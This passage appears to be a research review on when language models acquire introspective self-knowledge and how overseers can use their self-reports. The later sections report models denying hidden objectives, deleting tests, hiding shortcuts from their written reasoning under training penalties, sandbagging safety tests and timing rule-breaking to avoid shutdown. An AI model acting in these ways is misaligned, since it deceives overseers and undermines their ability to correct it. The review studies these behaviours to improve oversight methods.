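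Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but they doubted that it explained every case. Later studies support that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested pretraining checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. The probability of the right option and the Brier score, like accuracy, improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

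In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed, even under a continuous score. Above a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see a jump just because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a jump as a gradual change in a distribution seen through a coarse summary.

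The same split appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued its pretraining with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the data, some runs scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid option, while others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Many tests of self-knowledge also require a letter or a number, so a sudden gain on them may show only that the model has learned the answer format.

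*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden jumps in ability within ten Pythia training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models were tested on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability they gave the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between neighboring checkpoints. The timing of this jump varied with the random seed and was earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never learned the task.

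Each leap coincided with attention heads learning which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the leap gave it most of the later performance. These results meet all three conditions, although for much simpler abilities than self-knowledge. They also show why a single OLMo run can't establish when an ability usually appears, even if its curve rises sharply.

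Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a benchmark score should not be called emergence. They argue that emergence in complexity science requires a new internal organization that allows a simpler description of the system, and that it can be gradual.

### When only the criterion moves

Yes-or-no reports can jump for another reason. Suppose a model has a certain amount of evidence on each trial that researchers have altered its activations, and it answers yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion $k$. The evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 in unaltered trials and $d'$ in altered ones, so $d'$ measures sensitivity. With a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

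$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The table keeps sensitivity fixed at $d' = 1$ and moves only the criterion.

| Criterion $k$ | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2 points |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 34 points |
| 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34 points |
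| −1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14 points |
| −2 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 points |

Lowering the criterion from 3 to 1 raises hits minus false alarms from about 2 to 34 points, although the model is no better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. A stricter criterion can also raise this difference if the model starts out saying yes to nearly everything.

A prompt can sharply increase a model's measured introspection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI can introspect. Its detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If false positives started near zero, both increases could have occurred because the model became more willing to report an injection, with its sensitivity fixed at a d′ of about 2.3. But the model also identified the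 injected concepts more accurately, so the document may have done more than change its willingness to report them.

A shift in the criterion can't explain every improvement, because it only reveals sensitivity that the model's answers already have. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the Gemma 3 27B base model claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and in 39.5 to 41.7 percent of trials with a weak or moderate one. Its $d'$ was therefore about zero, and a stricter criterion would have lowered both rates by about the same amount. With the same false-alarm rate and a $d'$ of 1, it would have detected about 79 percent of injections. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise found no base model with more correct detections than false alarms.

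Post-training must therefore do more on this test than change how readily the model says yes. It may make the model sensitive to injections, or teach it to use information it already has when asked about them. The second possibility remains open because the OLMo base model answers at chance when asked whether a sentence was disturbed, but can almost always pick out which of two sentences was disturbed.

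### Sorting the development curves

The known curves fall into five groups, although some of them could change groups with a different test.

| Pattern | Results | What could change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Early, then flat | Calibration on ordinary text in Pythia; a probe's ability to find an altered sentence in OLMo 3 | Checkpoint spacing; injection strength |
| Gradual | Calibration on names in Pythia; multiple-choice calibration across Anthropic's four model sizes | Score; more seeds or sizes |
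| Late | OLMo's own answers about which sentence researchers disturbed; Qwen3-32B's reports of preferences it learned in fine-tuning | Checkpoint spacing and disturbance strength; model family and the layers that researchers train |
| Tied to one stage | OLMo's detection of injected concepts, which appears after DPO | Prompt and answer format |
| No detectable trend | Reports of behavioral tendencies in larger models; forecasts of coding success in the Llama and GPT families | More models, or models that differ only in size |

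Zhu and colleagues didn't test Pythia's public checkpoint at step 1,000, which would help show how quickly calibration on ordinary text improves. The early success of the OLMo 3 probe depends partly on the strength of the injection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe's accuracy was 98.3 percent when the injected vector was four times as large as a typical activation, but 76.9 percent when it was the same size as one. At some strengths, the probe did better on an early checkpoint than at the end of the first pretraining stage.

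Pythia's calibration and accuracy on names improved gradually and together, which makes real progress likely, but the evidence comes from a single run. The falling calibration error on the multiple-choice exam doesn't belong in the table, because it may only reflect a drift towards constant guessing.

Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo's last pretraining checkpoint located disturbances less accurately than the released base model did. Part of the improvement therefore probably came later, during mid-training or training on long documents.

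Among abilities measured with a continuous score, reporting learned preferences comes closest to appearing suddenly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the correlation between the preferences Qwen3-32B reported and those behind its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83 between fine-tuning checkpoints 1,000 and 3,000, while the choices improved only modestly. But Gemma 4 31B learned to report its preferences without this delay.

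The model size needed for this ability isn't fixed either, and can depend on which layers are trained. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. If they had tested only the usual method of training every layer, they might have concluded that a Qwen3 model needs more than 14 billion parameters to report its preferences accurately.

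When detection appears depends on how the question is asked. OLMo already showed some sensitivity to noise after SFT when it chose between two letters. The format may also put base models at a disadvantage, since they haven't learned the role of an assistant. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presented the experiment as a story or as a conversation between Alice and Bob, even the finished Gemma assistant reported injections that hadn't happened.

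The comparison of tendencies in *Strangers to Themselves* and the comparison of coding forecasts both used finished models, so neither shows how self-knowledge develops during a training run.

The table omits the ability to predict a single reply because no published study has traced it across pretraining checkpoints. Experiments that fine-tune models for this task wouldn't fully show when the ability appears. As Singh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning shows which abilities researchers can induce, and it may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing one that was already there.

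### Why a probe can't date the ability to report

A probe's success depends on its own training data as well as on the model. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to recognize moral content, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B spaced 1,000 steps apart. Average accuracy passed 70 percent at step 1,000 when two sentences differed by one loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", and at step 5,000 when the moral meaning depended on a combination of words.

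The second date ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how Reblitz-Richardson split the same sentences into training and test sets. The model and its checkpoints were the same each time, so this range doesn't measure how much the timing varies between training runs. Reblitz-Richardson describes the fastest changes as step-like at this checkpoint spacing but doesn't claim they are truly discontinuous.

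A probe also learns from labeled examples, so it could find the altered sentence more often than chance even in the untrained OLMo network, which could not answer questions. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, signs of an injection were clear inside the network but weakened in the final layers, and the model usually output a denial.

A model can also have information about itself in a place where its reports can't use it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compared 32 pairs of models that made equally consistent choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both depended most on the adapter at layer 38. In the others, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. This difference is closer to the internal reorganization that Krakauer and colleagues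 ask for than a jump in benchmark scores is, and a probe used only to detect the preferences could miss it.

To determine when the ability to report appears during training, researchers have to test the reports themselves. They could then adapt the method of Baherwani and colleagues to find out what an earlier checkpoint lacks. If an earlier OLMo checkpoint could identify the altered sentence after researchers copied in attention patterns from a later one, it already had the trace but didn't attend to the right place.

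### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would train the same model with at least five seeds and save checkpoints often. This would be expensive because the model would have to be large enough to understand questions about itself. Researchers could start studying calibration with the ten existing Pythia runs at each of the smaller sizes, since measuring it requires only token probabilities. To study models' reports about themselves, they could reset part of a trained model and continue its pretraining with many seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did, although this would show how a model relearns an ability rather than how it first learns it.

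Researchers wouldn't have to test every checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues located each leap with a binary search, which needs about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. But that method assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has gained it, and self-knowledge might appear and later disappear. A safer plan is to test checkpoints spread across the whole run, then every available checkpoint around the steepest changes.

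Researchers should use continuous scores. They can measure location by the probability the model assigns to the right sentence. They can report the Brier score together with AUROC for confidence, so that a change in average confidence isn't mistaken for better discrimination. They can measure detection by comparing the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" in altered and unaltered trials.

Estimating $d'$ from yes-or-no answers takes many unaltered trials when false alarms are rare. With a hit rate of 10 percent, $d'$ is 1.0 if the model raises one false alarm in 100 trials but 1.8 if it raises one in 1,000. A hundred unaltered trials are too few to distinguish these two false-alarm rates reliably.

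Researchers should test each checkpoint with both a fixed prompt and one tuned for that checkpoint on separate questions. They should tune the injection strength the same way and include ordinary comprehension questions to check that the checkpoint can handle the format. If scores jump with the fixed prompt but rise slowly from an earlier point with the tuned prompts, the jump came from the model learning to respond to the fixed prompt.

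The best control is a model trained from another seed, with the same size and data, at the same step. Each model should predict both its own behavior and the other's. Otherwise, better self-prediction at a later checkpoint could be mistaken for self-knowledge when the model has only learned more about language models in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, a model's behavior correlated at +0.53 with the average behavior of other models and at +0.24 with the predictions it made when it could see the test items. Early checkpoints may behave erratically, so a checkpoint study would also need that paper's correction for measurement noise.

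Finally, researchers should plot every run separately. If five runs each jump from 0.1 to 0.9 at different times, their average climbs in five steps of 0.16 and looks gradual. They should also decide in advance how to interpret the possible results:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Most runs leap within one or two gaps, with fixed and tuned prompts | The ability appears suddenly |
| Most runs leap, but at very different times | The ability appears suddenly, with no typical date |
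| Each run climbs slowly | The ability appears gradually |
| Only the fixed prompt produces a leap | The model has learned to respond to that prompt |
| The model from the other seed predicts the behavior equally well | The gain is general knowledge about models, not self-knowledge |

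## What self-reports can support in oversight

To use a model's self-reports, an overseer (the person or team responsible for catching the model's errors and misconduct) needs to know how accurate the reports are now and whether they would stay accurate if the model had something to hide. The overseer doesn't need to know when in training the model became able to make them.

### Four conditions for a useful report

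Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program can't pass, and an overseer asks the agent whether it took any shortcuts. The agent's answer is informative only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The network contains the information | Linear probes, compared with what an outsider could infer from the text | Probes trained on trivia don't predict success on math problems |
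| The model can use the information to answer | Questions with known answers; altering the activations to see whether the answer changes | An early OLMo checkpoint answers at chance although a probe finds the altered sentence |
| Training lets the model say so | The same question after each training stage and in different formats | Gemma reports far more injected concepts once researchers remove its refusal direction |
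| The model has no incentive to say otherwise | Tests in which an honest answer costs the model something; the rewards used in training | GPT-4.1 denies a hidden objective that its instructions tell it to conceal |

All four conditions have to hold in the same case. If each held in 88 percent of problematic cases, independently of the others, the model would report only about 60 percent of those cases (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60).

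*AuditBench* (2026) shows that training can change whether a model admits to a hidden behavior. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Training it not to confess then made it confess less often, and preference training suppressed confessions more effectively than supervised fine-tuning. Models that had learned their behavior from invented documents confessed more readily than those that had learned it from sample conversations.

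Incentives are the hardest condition to test. A model may report its mistakes when doing so has no consequences, but this doesn't show that it would report misconduct if it expected to be retrained as a result.

### How much an alarm or a silence is worth

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 cases are problematic. The model's self-reports flag 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

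| | Problematic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm | 30 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Model stays silent | 20 | 902.5 | 922.5 |

Only about 39 percent of the alarms are real, but they still help the overseer choose which cases to review. Reviewing the 78 flagged cases would find 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 8 percent for 78 cases chosen at random. When there is no alarm, the risk of a problem falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

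With a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, an alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by

$$\frac{H}{F} = \frac{0.60}{0.05} = 12,$$

and silence multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-H}{1-F} = \frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 0.42.$$

An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence than silence, but only if false alarms are rare. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about behaviors from *AuditBench* that it hadn't been trained to show. The model admitted to each of four behaviors on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5 percent. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since one of the behaviors was inventing citations, which ordinary models also do. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 20 percent instead of 5, only 14 percent of the alarms would be real.

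Further training can change both rates. The table compares the original checkpoint with three possible later ones on the same 1,000 cases, 50 of which contain problems. The figures for the stricter criterion assume normally distributed evidence, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no reports.

| Checkpoint | Hits | False alarms | Number of alarms | Alarms that are real | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
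| Original | 60% | 5% | 78 | 39% | 2.2% |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 33% | 1% | 26 | 64% | 3.4% |
| Reduced sensitivity | 20% | 5% | 58 | 17% | 4.2% |
| No sensitivity | 5% | 5% | 50 | 5% | 5.0% |

At the last checkpoint, the risk is 5 percent whether or not the model raises an alarm, so its reports are useless. It still raises 50 alarms, and an overseer couldn't tell from the alarms alone that they have become random. The number of alarms falls at each of the three later checkpoints, so an overseer who tracked only that number might conclude that the model was behaving better.

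### Using reports in practice

Overseers should measure hits and false alarms at the checkpoint in use, and again after any further training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning turned poor reports of preferences into fairly accurate ones. Further training could make reports less accurate just as fast. The tests should also use the same format as the real reports. *Who Put the I in AI?* found that most of the self-descriptions models had learned in post-training disappeared when the researchers left out the chat template.

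A test with only 50 planted problems can miss a large change in the hit rate. A measured rate of 60 percent would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 74 percent, so a later fall to 40 percent could easily go unnoticed. Planted problems may also make self-reports seem more accurate than they usually are, because models describe strong tendencies from recent fine-tuning better than their ordinary ones.

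The overseer should ask another model the same question, and also ask about AI systems in general. To forecast behavior, *Strangers to Themselves* recommends asking what capable AI agents would do on the exact test items, or measuring a similar model, because both avoid much of the favorable bias in self-reports. Asking a model which of two situations would lead it to misbehave more often also worked better than asking for a rate. Answers to the comparison question correlated with behavior at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct self-reports.

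Comparing a self-report with another model's judgment can show whether the self-report adds information. Suppose a second model reads the same transcripts and also catches 60 percent of problems with 5 percent false alarms. If both models flag the same cases, the self-report is redundant. If their errors are independent, together they catch 84 percent of problems, and the chance of a problem when neither flags a case falls to 0.9 percent. However, the combined false-alarm rate rises to nearly 10 percent.

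A model's admission is a reason to investigate, but it is not proof, because models can invent detailed confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher, yet confessed to specific goals that nobody had given it. Its confessions shared the theme of maximizing engagement and data, but their details depended largely on the question. Investigators should therefore look for evidence outside the confession. If a model admits to deleting a test, for example, they can check whether the test is missing.

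A model's denial of misconduct shouldn't replace a check the overseer would otherwise make. In a *Strangers to Themselves* test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, direct self-reports understated the rate of misuse by an average of 42 percentage points. A model that deliberately hides misconduct would also report almost none of the cases that matter most, even if it reliably reported honest mistakes.

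Evaluators should record refusals separately from denials, because counting a refusal as a denial would treat missing information as evidence that nothing is wrong. The grading instructions in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) distinguish a model that stands by its previous answer from one that declines to evaluate it.

### Training models to admit hidden objectives

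Developers can try to make admissions more likely through training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In half of the conversations, the assistant gave a wrong answer, then admitted it when the user asked whether the response was true. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so.

They tested the model on four long tasks with tool use or user dialogue. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even when other flights were much cheaper. The prompt stated the hidden objective and told the model to keep it confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with

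$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts true admissions, $FP$ false admissions and $FN$ false denials. The original model always denied having a hidden objective, for a score of 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average, with false admissions in at most 1 percent of control cases.

Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original model. When the prompt also included an innocent cover story, the fine-tuned model revealed as much as before in three of the four tasks. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than starting with an open one, and questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives.

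These results show that training can make a model more likely to disclose something it has been told to hide. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the hidden objective was in the prompt, where the model could read it. The fine-tuned model reported what its instructions were, whether or not it had carried them out. An objective acquired during training might be much harder for a model to report. The fine-tuning also taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers, which developers wouldn't want in a product, and it didn't significantly reduce how often the model completed its hidden objectives.

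### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to report whether it followed its instructions. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only on honesty and completeness, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, even if the model admits to a violation.

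Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should be the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission with probability $a$ and a false denial with probability $d$. Training then favors honesty when

$$a > d.$$

A model that cheated on a programming test can show exactly how it did so, which makes $a$ high. The argument is weaker for misconduct that the judge can't detect without help. If the judge accepted 90 percent of admissions but 95 percent of denials, the model would get more reward by denying.

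OpenAI tested the argument with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to cheat on instructions about sentence length by writing the required count after each sentence, even when the count was wrong. The judge's accuracy on the answers fell. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly 100 percent of its violations.

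Averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke an instruction. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 44 percent if it broke one in only 10 percent of cases.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training in a somewhat improved version. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, but its confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of the missed confessions on that test were borderline, with the model admitting to wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training.

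OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions in its original experiments to confusion rather than concealment, so the improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. To test honesty directly, researchers would need situations in which the model already lies in its confessions before training. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly when asked about specific problems without revealing others that overseers didn't think to ask about.

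Training on self-reports can also teach a model to use signals that only correlate with the truth, like the input cues that Singh and colleagues found in their label-prediction test. A model trained to confess could learn which tasks models often cheat on, and confess on those whether or not it cheated. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's reports on pairs of attempts at the same task, where it cheated in only one of the two.

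Training a model's reports can also change the behavior they describe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in a separate adapter that is switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the main model behaves. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a more hopeful result for training the model itself. Models that learned to explain the predictions of similar models often explained their own current behavior more faithfully than the behavior of the models they had trained on. This happened only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the model's own behavior.

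### When training penalizes openness

Penalizing misconduct can remove the evidence of it rather than the misconduct itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Overseers use written reasoning much as they use self-reports, to learn what a model did and why, although it isn't an answer to a question about the model itself.

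*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the shortcuts also became 26 percent more frequent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, but the number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer relying on that reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

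In a small run that was not part of any production model, mentions of shortcuts declined when the model was penalized for what it wrote in its reasoning. They stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, if developers punish a model for what it confesses, they may teach it to stop confessing.

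### Whether better self-knowledge is desirable

More accurate self-prediction would make warnings and abstention more useful. If the reports in the invented example caught 90 percent of problems instead of 60, with the same false-alarm rate, the risk of a problem when the model reports none would fall to about 0.6 percent. An agent that could predict which tasks it would fail could pass them to a person before doing any damage, whereas today's overconfident agents often attempt them.

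A misaligned model could use knowledge of its own abilities to judge when misconduct would succeed. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* examines this risk by applying models' forecasts on coding tasks to simplified scenarios. In one, a system breaks a rule only when it is confident of success, and a failed attempt may get it shut down. For many of the models, using the forecasts roughly doubled the estimated chance of success compared with acting at random. These estimates are uncertain, and coding tasks are a poor substitute for evading oversight. Newer and more capable models had no consistent advantage once the researchers controlled for their ability to do the tasks.

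Poor self-knowledge can sometimes help overseers. In one scenario, a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a safety test. Overconfidence would make it score even lower than it intended, because it would also fail questions it had expected to get right. All the models would have scored low enough to arouse suspicion. This protection may not last, since future models could learn from published research that models tend to be overconfident and adjust their forecasts.

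Whether better self-knowledge makes a model safer depends largely on whether the model reports it honestly. An overseer can act on the doubts a model reports, but only the model benefits if it conceals them. This is a reason to test honesty under pressure before training a model to predict its own success. Overseers can also get some of this information from linear probes, which don't require changing the model.
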